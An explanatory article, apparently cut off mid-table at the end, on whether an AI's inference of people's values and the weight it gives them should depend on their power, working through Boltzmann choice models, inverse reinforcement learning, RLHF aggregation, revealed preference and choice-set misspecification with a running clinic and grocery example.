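# Should the Values an AI Infers from a Person Depend on That Person's Power?

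## What it means for inferred values to depend on power

Preference inference is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to work out what people want by looking at what they do and say, so that a machine can act on it. It is a large part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. People who want the same thing can behave differently because they differ in money, free time, knowledge and standing. When people want different things, these inequalities can also determine who gets their way. This raises the question of how far an AI should let a person's power affect what it thinks they value and how much it counts those values. Researchers in machine learning, welfare economics, voting theory and political philosophy have each worked on part of this question.

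Suppose two people, Ada and Ben, use the same AI, which books appointments at their local clinic and advises the clinic on its opening hours. Ada has little money and no car, works shifts that her employer announces a day ahead, and skims the clinic's messages during breaks. Ben has savings, a car, a flexible job, and a sister who is a nurse and explains the options to him. Both prefer seeing a doctor in person to talking to one by phone, and their preferences are equally strong. Ben books visits, but Ada mostly books phone calls because for a visit she would lose half a day's pay and take four buses. What should the AI infer that each of them wants?

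Now suppose the clinic can afford to open early or late, but not both, and Ada wants evenings while Ben wants mornings. Even an AI that knew both minds perfectly would need some view of how much each person counts in order to choose. Better evidence could in principle settle what Ada wants, but how much her wish should count against Ben's is an ethical question that no amount of data about the two of them will answer.

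### Competence, opportunity and influence

"Power" can mean several things. In its discussion of abilities, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among a person's powers both competence (someone can understand French) and opportunity (the same person can understand French now that he has sobered up). For an AI that serves many people, a person's influence over others also matters.

Competence here means how well a person's choices serve their own aims, given their knowledge, skill and attention. Ben's sister raises his competence. Opportunity is the set of things a person can choose, given their money, time, rights and health. Ada's opportunity is small. Influence is a person's ability to change what other people do, including the AI's builders. If Ben knows a member of the clinic's board and has time to answer the software company's surveys, he has influence that Ada lacks.

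Money helps with competence, opportunity and influence, which is probably why people rarely distinguish them in everyday speech. But a person can easily have one without the others. A bedridden actuary may be very good at choosing but have few options, while an heir with many options may choose badly. Competence and opportunity shape the behaviour that the AI observes, whereas influence has more effect on whose behaviour the builders collect data on and whose complaints they act on.

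In AI, "capability" usually means skill, what a system is able to do. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen uses it to mean opportunity. His *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005) defines it as "the opportunity to achieve valuable combinations of human functionings", where functionings are the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A legal right does not guarantee this opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. Income does not guarantee it either, since a disabled person can do far less with the same money than an able-bodied person. An AI that estimated Ada's opportunities from her bank balance alone would therefore get them wrong. The political theorist Keith Dowding argues that Sen's capabilities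 reduce to individual power, so it is reasonable to treat opportunity as a kind of power.

### From behaviour to a decision

To choose a single action that serves both Ada and Ben, the AI first infers a utility function for each of them from their observed behaviour. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, which is higher the more the person wants that outcome. The AI then needs a common scale, because one unit for Ada may not match one unit for Ben. Finally, it multiplies each person's utilities by a weight, adds the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

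*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) sets out these steps for the allocation of donor hearts. The method elicits from each stakeholder a list of weights on the features of an outcome, rescales every list, treated as a vector, to the same length, and takes the unweighted average. According to the paper, aggregation "requires fixing a common normalization", but the method could equally well have made the entries of each list add up to one.

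Designers must make such choices themselves. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, lists three that they must make at the outset: who has standing, how to measure each person's values, and how to combine them. Someone without standing has, in effect, a weight of zero. Any process for settling these questions would already need participants and a counting rule. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which came about in the United States and elsewhere when men voted for it.

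For the step from behaviour to utility, the usual tool is the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(c) ∝ exp(β·u(c))

Here c is one of the person's options, u(c) is the utility they get from it, and P(c) is the probability that they choose it. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get actual probabilities, divide each exp(β·u(c)) by the sum of those terms over the choice set, which is the set of all the options. The rationality parameter β expresses how reliably the person picks what they value more. If a visit is worth one unit more to Ben than a phone call, he chooses the visit 73 percent of the time when β is 1, 95 percent when β is 3, and 50 percent when β is 0. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls the rule the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan,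 Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that the rule treats human error as random noise, whereas people err in systematic ways, for instance by misjudging small probabilities.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour with a high total score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes IRL as the inverse, taking behaviour as input and producing a reward function. A typical method tries candidate reward functions, predicts how a person with each one would probably act (often by the Boltzmann rule), and keeps the candidate that best fits the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng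 and Stuart Russell. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. But behaviour alone never determines the reward function, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The method therefore needs outside assumptions, including some about what the person was able to do. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person chooses only among the actions feasible in their situation.

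Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a chatbot to behave as people want, mostly works from comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model, which scores responses, until its scores predict those picks. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The formula that links scores to picks is the Boltzmann rule with two options, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that developers normally fix β at one number for all the feedback. If Ada and Ben were annotators, Ada's picks at the end of a double shift would get the same β as Ben's after a good night's sleep.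 The standard method also never estimates a separate utility for either of them. It treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, so scaling and weighting happen unseen as the reward model is fitted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule, which need not match society's preferences.

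When designers do keep people separate, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

W(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x)

Here x is a possible decision, i stands for each person affected, uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from x on the common scale, wᵢ is person i's welfare weight, and Σ means "add up over everyone". The AI picks the x that makes W largest. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use this form with weights that add up to one. They cite a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi as the reason to consider only weighted sums.

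Suppose evening opening is worth 3 to Ada and 1 to Ben, while morning opening is worth 1 to Ada and 2 to Ben. With weights of one half each, evenings score 2 and mornings 1.5, so the clinic opens in the evening. If Ben's weight rises to 0.7 and Ada's falls to 0.3, mornings win by 1.7 to 1.6. The two options tie when Ben's weight is two thirds, and mornings win above that. Keeping the weights equal and doubling every number in Ben's utility function also produces a tie. A larger scale has the same effect as a larger weight, so a designer who has promised equal weights can still favour Ben through the choice of units.

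### Two separate requirements

"The AI should ignore how powerful people are" could mean two things, which call for different designs. Power-invariant inference requires the AI to infer the same values for two people who differ in power but not in values. Power-invariant weighting requires the AI to give a person's preferences the same weight when that person's power changes.

The requirement on inference has a slightly paradoxical consequence: to satisfy it, the AI has to pay attention to power. Write B(v, p) for the behaviour of a person with values v and power p, and f for the AI's method of inference. The requirement is then

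f(B(v, p), p) = f(B(v, p′), p′)

for any values v and any two levels of power p and p′. Ada and Ben share the same v in the matter of doctors, yet they behave differently. A method that looks at behaviour alone and takes it at face value will credit them with different values. To reach the same answer from different evidence, f needs p as an input. (An AI could also meet the condition by crediting everybody with the same stock values whatever they did, so invariance is worth having only together with accuracy.)

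If Ada needs a doctor ten times in a year, she might phone nine times because she cannot get to the clinic, and visit once, when she has the day off and the bus fare. An AI that assumes both options were open every time will treat all ten as free choices. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule yields nine calls to one visit when a call is worth about 2.2 units more than a visit (the natural logarithm of 9), so the AI infers that Ada strongly prefers the phone. This is the reverse of her actual preference, and the AI may stop offering her visits. An AI that took into account which days she could reach the clinic would discard the nine calls, since a person with one option takes it whatever it is worth to them. It would then have only one observation in favour of visits, compared with Ben's ten free choices. Even a sound method will usually give less certain estimates for the person with fewer opportunities.

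The mistake can also arise when two people behave identically. Sen compares Mahatma Gandhi on hunger strike with a victim of famine. Neither eats, but Gandhi could have. An observer who knew nothing about their opportunities would have to attribute the same wishes to both.

Differences in competence cause a similar problem. If Ada misreads the booking page and picks at random half the time, an AI that assumes she chooses as carefully as Ben will mistake her scattered choices for indifference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several earlier results in which learning how people fall short of optimal choice made it possible to infer what they wanted more accurately. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) applies the point to robots, whose human partners can look irrational just because each side is wrong about what the other can do. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for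 Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) shows, for individual rationality parameters, that comparisons alone reveal only β multiplied by the strength of the preference, which limits how much an AI can learn about a person's β.

An AI could copy what people do without inferring their values. For Ada that would mean more phone calls. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, contrasts imitation, which can at best match human performance, with learning what people care about so that a machine can do better for them than they could themselves. An assistant of the second kind might find Ada a lift to the clinic, but only if it had worked out that she wanted to go.

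A procedure can meet either requirement and fail the other. An AI might model Ada's circumstances carefully and learn exactly how much she wants evening opening, but then give Ben a weight of 0.7 because he pays for the premium plan. Its inference is power-invariant, but its weighting is not. Another AI might give everyone the same weight but take Ada's phone calls at face value. When the clinic asks whether to pay for more doctors' hours or more phone lines, this AI would give Ada's preference full weight but wrongly count it in favor of phone lines.

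### Positions on the weights

An AI can give more weight to the powerful, equal weight to everyone, or more weight to the weak. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists equal weighting and max-min welfare, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares, among the rules that "encode different normative priorities". Choosing among the three weightings is normative in the same way.

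Markets, which Baum describes with the phrase "voting with dollars", already give more weight to the powerful. Defenders of this weighting can appeal to different kinds of power, arguing that people with money pay for the system, that competent people judge better, or that people with influence will abandon an arrangement that gives them too little.

Equal weight is the principle behind one person, one vote. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the programmers of an AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

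The limiting case of giving more weight to the weak is leximin, a rule Sen discussed in the 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, part of The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. Leximin ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares, looks at the second worst-off only to break a tie, and so on upward. It compares people's levels of utility, so it helps people with little power only to the extent that they are also badly off. Milder ways of favoring the weak give Ada a somewhat larger wᵢ.

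A designer can also end up in one of these positions without choosing it. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite several studies in which RLHF gave minority groups less weight, although the method has no explicit setting for anyone's weight. And because there are several kinds of power, a person can hold more than one position at once. Someone might want the clinic's AI to give extra weight to people who understand medicine and also to people who cannot afford it. Ben then gains from one adjustment and Ada from the other, and their weights depend on the size of each.

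## What the person could have chosen

A choice is evidence of what someone wants only in relation to the options they passed up. In the Boltzmann rule, those options appear in the denominator, which has a term for every option c′ in the choice set C:

P(c | C) = exp(β·u(c)) / Σ exp(β·u(c′))

The numerator depends only on the option the person chose, so opportunity enters the inference through the denominator.

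Suppose an AI that orders groceries sees Ada buy packaged food. It thinks she is equally likely to value fresh food 2 units above packaged or packaged food 2 units above fresh. With β set to 1, if the shop sold both, someone who prefers packaged food would buy it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and someone who prefers fresh food would buy packaged with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, so the AI's belief that Ada prefers packaged food rises from 0.50 to 0.88. But if Ada's shop stocks only packaged food, the denominator contains only the term for packaged food, and she buys it with probability 1 whichever she prefers, so the AI's belief should stay at 0.50.

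More data makes the mistake worse, because each further purchase multiplies the odds by about 7.4. After three purchases, the AI is more than 99 percent sure of something it has no evidence for.

An AI could instead treat what the shop sells as uncertain. If it gives even odds that fresh food was on sale, one packaged purchase brings its probability that Ada prefers packaged food to 0.63. Ten packaged purchases in a row bring that above 0.99 if the AI treats availability as a new coin toss each week, but only to 0.56 if it assumes that Ada either always or never has access to fresh food. The second figure is lower because someone with access would probably have bought fresh food at least once in ten weeks, even if she liked it less. Poverty and bad bus routes tend to last, so the second assumption is usually better.

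### Revealed preference and the budget

Economists have a theory of inference from choices that makes the budget part of the definition. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace it to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. A person who buys the bundle of goods x reveals a preference for x over another bundle y only if y would have cost no more:

p·x ≥ p·y

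Here p is the list of prices at the time, and p·x is the total cost of x. Suppose a packaged dinner costs $3 and a fresh one $5. Ada spends $21 on seven packaged dinners. Seven fresh ones would have cost $35, so her purchase is no evidence of which she prefers. Ben spends $35 on seven fresh dinners when he could have bought seven packaged ones for $21, so he reveals a preference for the fresh ones. If fresh dinners fell to $2.50 each and Ada still bought seven packaged ones, she would reveal a preference for the packaged ones.

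In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to apply the idea to a finite list of purchases. Afriat's theorem gives the exact condition under which some utility function fits them all: whenever a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, x must have cost at least as much as y on the day the person bought y. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) treats the theorem as a form of IRL and also applies it to radar systems. The theorem gives an AI a cautious way to learn from Ada, but it takes what she spent as her budget and counts only money, so it leaves out bus rides and lost shifts unless someone adds them to the price.

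The analyst often doesn't know which options a person had. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, report that the most common response is to assume, often implicitly, that everyone chose from everything on the market, or from some known part of it. They instead assume only that each person had some minimum number of options. If there are three products and everyone can choose from at least two, nobody chooses the one they like least, so a purchase still shows that the buyer prefers that product to at least one of the others.

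They tested the method on car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the part of a claim that they pay themselves. A household might ignore low deductibles because the premiums strain its budget, or high ones because it couldn't pay them after a crash. More than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only by restricting their options. With those restrictions, low levels of risk aversion were enough to explain the data, whereas some earlier studies had estimated implausibly high levels. An analyst who ignores constraints could therefore mistake a shortage of cash for a fear of risk. However, the method doesn't show whether a household couldn't afford an option, never received a quote for it, or overlooked it.

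Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, found a similar bias in estimates of which breakfast cereals people like. They used repeated purchases by the same households to estimate choice sets and preferences together. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, describe a related method, which builds a set from things the person has chosen, since those at least were available. This works badly for someone who has only bought one thing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) also points out that something hidden, such as a lack of cash, may affect both what people want and what they can get. The analyst then needs richer data or stronger assumptions.

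### When the AI has the wrong choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In one example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper pack concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

An AI can easily discover this kind of error only when it has assumed too few options. If it assumes that Ada can't get fresh food and she comes home with spinach, it has seen something it thought impossible, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe behaviour. But if it wrongly assumes that she can get fresh food, it won't discover the mistake when she never buys any, because she could have chosen not to. They therefore focused on cases where the robot thinks the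 person's actual choice was possible, and sorted them by how the two choice sets overlap and whether the best option of all was open to the person. Regret, in the last column, is the loss from using the wrong choice set.

| Class | Choice set the robot assumes | Best option overall | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits some of the person's options | In both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | Has all of the person's options, plus extras | In both sets | −0.04 |
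| A3 | Omits some and adds others | In both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | Has all of the person's options, plus extras | Only in the robot's set | 0.228 |
| B3 | Omits some and adds others | Only in the robot's set | 2.059 |

The figures come from simulations on four 20-by-20 grids with lava on some squares. A path starts in the top left corner, and its score depends on how much lava it crosses, how many steps it takes and whether it reaches a goal in the bottom right. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets on each grid, for 24 cases. In each case, a simulated person demonstrated the best path in her own choice set. The robot then inferred how she scored paths, once using her real choice set and once using the wrong one, and planned a path from each inference. Regret is the true score of the first planned path minus that of the second, so it is negative when the error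 helps.

Median regret was zero in every class, so the error often didn't affect the robot's performance. The harm came from a few cases in B3, where regret reached 24.7, compared with a maximum of 1.6 in B2. In one illustration, the person had two poor paths and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the worse path and thought she could have taken shorter paths with less lava. It therefore concluded that she liked long walks through lava, when in fact she disliked them.

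Overrating a weak person's options is an error of type A2 or B2. If the AI wrongly assumes Ada could have had oysters, which she would have refused anyway, the error is A2, which on average helped slightly. If it wrongly assumes she could have had the fresh food she would have liked best, the error is B2. If it also misses options she does have, such as a neighbour's vegetable patch, the error is B3. Designers who live like Ben could easily credit Ada with options she lacks and miss ones she has.

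Freedman and colleagues explain why B2 is usually milder than B3. When the robot's set contains everything the person could have done, and she had more than one option, her choice can't be the worst in the set. People with the fewest options lose this protection. Ada, in the packaged-food example, had only one option. If she prefers fresh food, her purchase is the worst option in the AI's set, and the AI becomes 88 percent confident of the reverse of her preference.

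The paper also proves that average regret is zero under two conditions: the AI is as likely to mistake one choice set for another as the reverse, and the person would make the same choice from either set. Swapping the two sets then turns a loss into an equal gain. Neither condition fits Ada. She would choose differently if she could get fresh food, and errors about poor people's options probably don't balance out, since designers are more likely to assume a car than to overlook one. For the same reason, the advice Freedman and colleagues draw from their results, to err towards a large assumed choice set, suits Ben better than Ada. They concede that drawing choice sets at random isn't realistic.

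They did test one realistic bias, on a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might on hearing the word "goal", while the robot assumed that the person could also stop elsewhere. Only a path that stopped elsewhere avoided the lava, so the person demonstrated a long route through it. Regret was 0.666. The change in entropy, a measure of how uncertain a belief is, was −0.614. In their convention, the negative sign means that the wrong choice set left the robot less sure than the right one would have. This is a single constructed case, but the constraint was entirely in the person's head. Ada's choice set should exclude options she has never heard of, just as it should exclude options she can't afford.

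Some of the damage depends on how much the AI trusts people to choose well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a theoretical result that methods that assume perfect choice are not robust to any error in their model of the person, while the Boltzmann rule tolerates a fairly wide range of errors. An AI that assumed perfect choice would have gone from 0.50 to certainty after Ada's first purchase.

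An AI can also underrate people's options. In *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019) found that a lack of shops selling healthy food explains little of the nutritional gap between rich and poor households, though many American policymakers have blamed it for unhealthy diets in poor neighbourhoods. They studied the grocery purchases of about 61,000 households a year. When a supermarket opened nearby, people's diets hardly improved. Even households in postal areas with no supermarket bought 85 percent of their groceries from supermarkets. In a simulation, giving the poorest quarter of households the products and prices available to the richest quarter closed only about a tenth of the gap.

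Given these figures, an AI would probably be wrong to attribute all of Ada's packaged food purchases to her local shops. But the simulation did not change people's incomes. The poorest quarter would be willing to pay $0.43 per 1,000 calories for the healthiest diet instead of the least healthy, and the richest would be willing to pay $1.14. A tight budget could produce that difference even between people with identical tastes. Education and knowledge of nutrition accounted for about a third of the income-related differences in estimated preferences, which suggests that competence matters too.

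Underestimating Ada's options usually does less harm than overestimating them. If fresh food was on sale and the AI assumes it wasn't, its belief stays at 0.50 when it should be 0.88. The AI may keep recommending vegetables to someone who doesn't want them, but it isn't confident in something false.

### Do people allow for constraints?

People face the same problem when they watch one another. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that even young children assume that others act to get the largest reward after subtracting the effort and other drawbacks involved, and use this assumption to infer what others want from what they do. An AI that reasons this way can account for options that are available but hard to get. Suppose Ada can buy fresh food, but only at a shop an hour away, and the trip lowers her utility by 3 units. One packaged purchase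 should then raise the AI's belief that she prefers packaged food to 0.58, rather than the 0.88 it would reach if it ignored the trip.

In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, and cookies when the cookies were closer. They concluded that the puppet preferred crackers, although it had chosen each once. In another, two puppets took cookies from a low box and left crackers on a high one. The children knew that one puppet much preferred crackers and that the other liked both equally. Asked which puppet couldn't climb, they chose the one that preferred crackers, though neither had tried to climb. When two puppets refused to help someone work a toy, two-year-olds judged the puppet that found the toy difficult to be nicer. According to *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (2016), three- and four-year-olds infer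 a preference from one choice of toy, but young children don't infer one when the choice was constrained.

Adults look worse in some famous experiments. *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) asked people to estimate a writer's or speaker's true opinion on a controversial topic. In the best-known version, students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew an instructor had assigned the position, they tended to think the writer held it. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character or attitudes even when the situation constrained it. The effect itself is solid. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) reproduced it, according to FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

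It is less clear that this is really a bias. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that instructions rarely determine what people do. They cite an experiment in which fewer than 70 percent of students agreed to write in favour of a controversial school policy. Suppose half a class supports some policy, and every supporter writes the essay as told but only six in ten opponents do. An observer who reads an essay in favour should then raise the estimated chance that its writer is a supporter from 50 to about 63 percent. In their model, the log odds of an action (the logarithm of the probability of acting divided by the probability of not acting) are the sum of the pressure of the situation and the person's own inclination, so strong pressure weakens the evidence about inclination without removing it. This defends observers who draw some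 conclusion about Ada when fresh food is an hour away, but not those who draw one when her shop sells nothing but what she bought.

Children are also less likely to take a constraint into account when it never changes. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *How barriers become invisible*, told 133 children aged 5 to 12 about small girls whose teacher made them pick a toy. One toy was within reach and another was on a high shelf. Children answered correctly if they declined to say that the girl liked her toy more and gave the shelf as the reason. Among children who heard about three such girls in a row, correct answers fell from 38 percent for the first girl to 11 percent for the third. When there was no second toy, the figure was 27 percent for both the first and third girls. Children who first heard about two girls with a free choice did better on the third girl, who had no free choice.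 An AI that learns from a neighbourhood where everyone faces the same limits also lacks this contrast, so it may need records from places where people like Ada have more to choose from.

Stereotypes can make constraints on choice easier to overlook. In *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice*, most of 246 children ignored the lack of alternatives when a choice fitted a stereotype, such as a girl playing with a doll when it was the only toy available. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found a related fault in the language models it tested, which gave marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. The study concerned explanations of success and failure, so it is only indirect evidence about how models infer preferences.

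Professionals also make this mistake. *Inflated Applicants*, which examines how they evaluate performance, describes the remedy as subtraction. If a skating judge is known to score two tenths of a point too high, you subtract two tenths from the judge's scores. An AI could make this correction more reliably than a person, but only if someone told it how much to subtract for Ada's bus rides.

### When there was only one option

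If the AI knows that Ada's shop sells only packaged food, it avoids the error, but it learns from her purchase only that she would rather eat packaged food than go without dinner. Barseghyan and colleagues note that their model has no empirical content if everyone might have had just one option, because any preferences would then fit any purchases.

Her hundredth packaged dinner adds no evidence either, because both hypotheses predict it with certainty. The AI's belief stays at 0.50, the figure its designers assumed at the start. If they had started at 0.80 because people in Ada's neighbourhood buy a lot of packaged food, the belief would stay at 0.80 however long the AI watched her, even though her neighbours may have had no more choice than she did.

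The obvious remedy is to ask Ada, and it is probably best to begin with facts, such as what else the shop had and how far away the next one is. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person, and Barseghyan and colleagues call for surveys that measure people's choice sets directly. The answers will stop the AI from treating forced purchases as free ones, though they won't reveal what Ada likes.

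The AI could also ask which she would buy if the shop sold both at the same price. People's real options can distort their answers to hypothetical questions too. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* considers surveys in which people may decline everything on offer. Someone who declines is comparing the offer with what they can get in real life. Offered a box of vegetables for $10, Ben might refuse because he has a good greengrocer, while Ada accepts because she has none. An AI that overlooked the greengrocer would conclude that Ada likes vegetables more than Ben does, even if their tastes are the same.

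Hypothetical answers are also unreliable when the person has little experience of the options. In another experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, two puppets chose one unfamiliar fruit over another, and one of them then said "yuck". Four-year-olds could tell that the puppet that said "yuck" was the one that had never seen the fruits before. Ada's guess about meals she has never cooked may be no more reliable than that puppet's choice. She may also have stopped wanting what she can't have.

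Giving Ada a real choice avoids some of this problem. If the AI arranged for her to have either kind of food delivered for a week at the same price, and she picked fresh, the probability it assigns to her preferring packaged food would fall from 0.50 to 0.12. If she picked packaged, it would rise to 0.88, and this time her choice would be good evidence. Someone would have to pay for the trial, and it would have to remove the constraints that actually limit her choice. If Ada gets home from a double shift with no time to cook, she may choose packaged food even when fresh food costs the same and is delivered.

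## How skilfully the person chooses

Even when an AI knows what Ada could have chosen, it has to work out how much of her behaviour reflects what she wants and how much reflects mistakes. Suppose that every few months an electricity company offers her and Ben a fixed price or a variable one. Each prefers the fixed price by 2 units of utility. Ben reads the terms at his desk. Ada reads them on the bus after a night shift and chooses less reliably, so her β is 0.5 and his is 1.

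With two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(A) − u(B))))

where A is the fixed price and B the variable one. Ben picks the fixed price 88 percent of the time and Ada 73 percent. An AI that watches them for long enough will learn these percentages accurately, but they reveal only the product of β and the utility gap, which is 2 for Ben and 1 for Ada. Ada's product fits a β of 0.5 with a gap of 2, which is the truth, but it fits a β of 1 with a gap of 1 equally well. If the AI assumes that everyone has a β of 1, it will conclude that she cares half as much as Ben does. Low competence looks like weak desire.

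In a small sample, Ada's low competence can hide which option she prefers. After five choices, there is a 12 percent chance that she has picked the variable price more often than the fixed one, compared with about 1 percent for Ben.

Economists who study choices call β "scale", and some have tried to estimate differences in scale separately from differences in taste. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that these attempts are misguided. They accept that people differ in scale, but the formula contains only the product of scale and taste, so a model with a separate random term for scale is the old model written differently. They say that when such a model fits the data better, it is because it allows the product to vary more flexibly across the population.

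Their argument allows models that tie scale to something the analyst can measure. An AI could compare Ada's choices after night shifts with her choices on days off. If the product is 1 after shifts and 2 on days off, and her tastes are the same on both, then her β must be twice as high on days off. This works only if her tastes are the same, and it doesn't show how her β on a day off compares with Ben's.

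Ada's β matters less when an AI infers how she trades one thing off against another. If she also dislikes long contracts, a low β shrinks her apparent dislike of both long contracts and high bills by the same factor. The ratio between the two stays the same, so the AI can still infer how much more she would pay each month to avoid a long contract. An AI that only advises Ada can therefore do much of its job without knowing her β. It needs β to compare the strength of her wishes with Ben's, as it must in a group decision.

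### Any behaviour fits any values

The parameter β describes only random slips, and the problem is much worse if the AI allows for every kind of mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the person's wants into actions and includes all their biases, so the person's behaviour π is p(R). The AI sees π and has to recover R.

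Suppose Ada pays her electricity bill late every quarter and is charged a fee. Several explanations fit her behaviour. The natural one is that she dislikes the fee and forgets the date. She could also be perfectly rational and enjoy paying late, have no preferences at all and pay late out of habit, or hate paying late and always do the opposite of what is best for her. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a way of turning preferences into actions) connects the two. The proof is trivial, since one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. The result holds even if the AI knows the person's behaviour and environment perfectly, so more observation wouldn't help.

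The AI's loss could be very large. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits all the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible for any AI under any reward function.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that choosing the simplest theory doesn't help here. The strange explanations of Ada's late payments are about as simple as any explanation can be, because a short program can build each of them directly from a record of what she does. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds very little to the program's length, so the AI can't use simplicity to work out whether Ada hates the fee or loves it.

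The natural explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify when Ada makes mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the natural explanation is longer but don't prove it. The theorems about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

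People regularly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI would need such assumptions too. Even the weak assumption that people usually act for their own good rules out the possibility that a person always acts against it. A designer could also assume that people choose almost as the Boltzmann rule predicts and use data to correct the details, or could train a model of human error on tasks where the goal is known.

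But these assumptions aren't neutral about power. If the designer assumes that people nearly always do what is best for them, the AI will conclude that Ada hardly minds the fee. If the designer assumes that people with irregular hours often forget bills, the AI will conclude that she minds it and needs a reminder. Her payment record can't show which is right, because both assumptions predict the same record. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, no data will change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. Which assumption is right hardly matters for predicting when Ada will pay, but it matters if the AI could set up automatic payment for her.

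An AI that only predicted behaviour would need no assumption about rationality, but it couldn't tell whether a policy would leave people better off. Rawat and Rust illustrate this with Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with too little variation to show how people would respond to a lower tax. By inferring what drivers wanted, economists estimated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher petrol tax would leave most Danes better off. But if poorer drivers choose cars less reliably, or under assumptions that the model gets wrong, the estimate of who gains could be wrong.

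### When the AI has the wrong model of the chooser

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so we need to know which errors are tolerable. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) suppose that the AI has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the AI's model of the chooser were correct. They then ask whether acting on that reward function would still lead to the right behaviour. The table gives their main results. In the first two rows, the AI models the chooser with the Boltzmann rule.

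| What the AI gets wrong | What it is still sure to learn |
|---|---|
| The value of β | The person's full ranking of courses of action |
| The pattern of mistakes, where the person still takes the best action most often | The best course of action |
| It assumes perfect choice, but the person makes mistakes | No guarantee |
| How much the person discounts the future | No guarantee |
| What the person's actions lead to | No guarantee |

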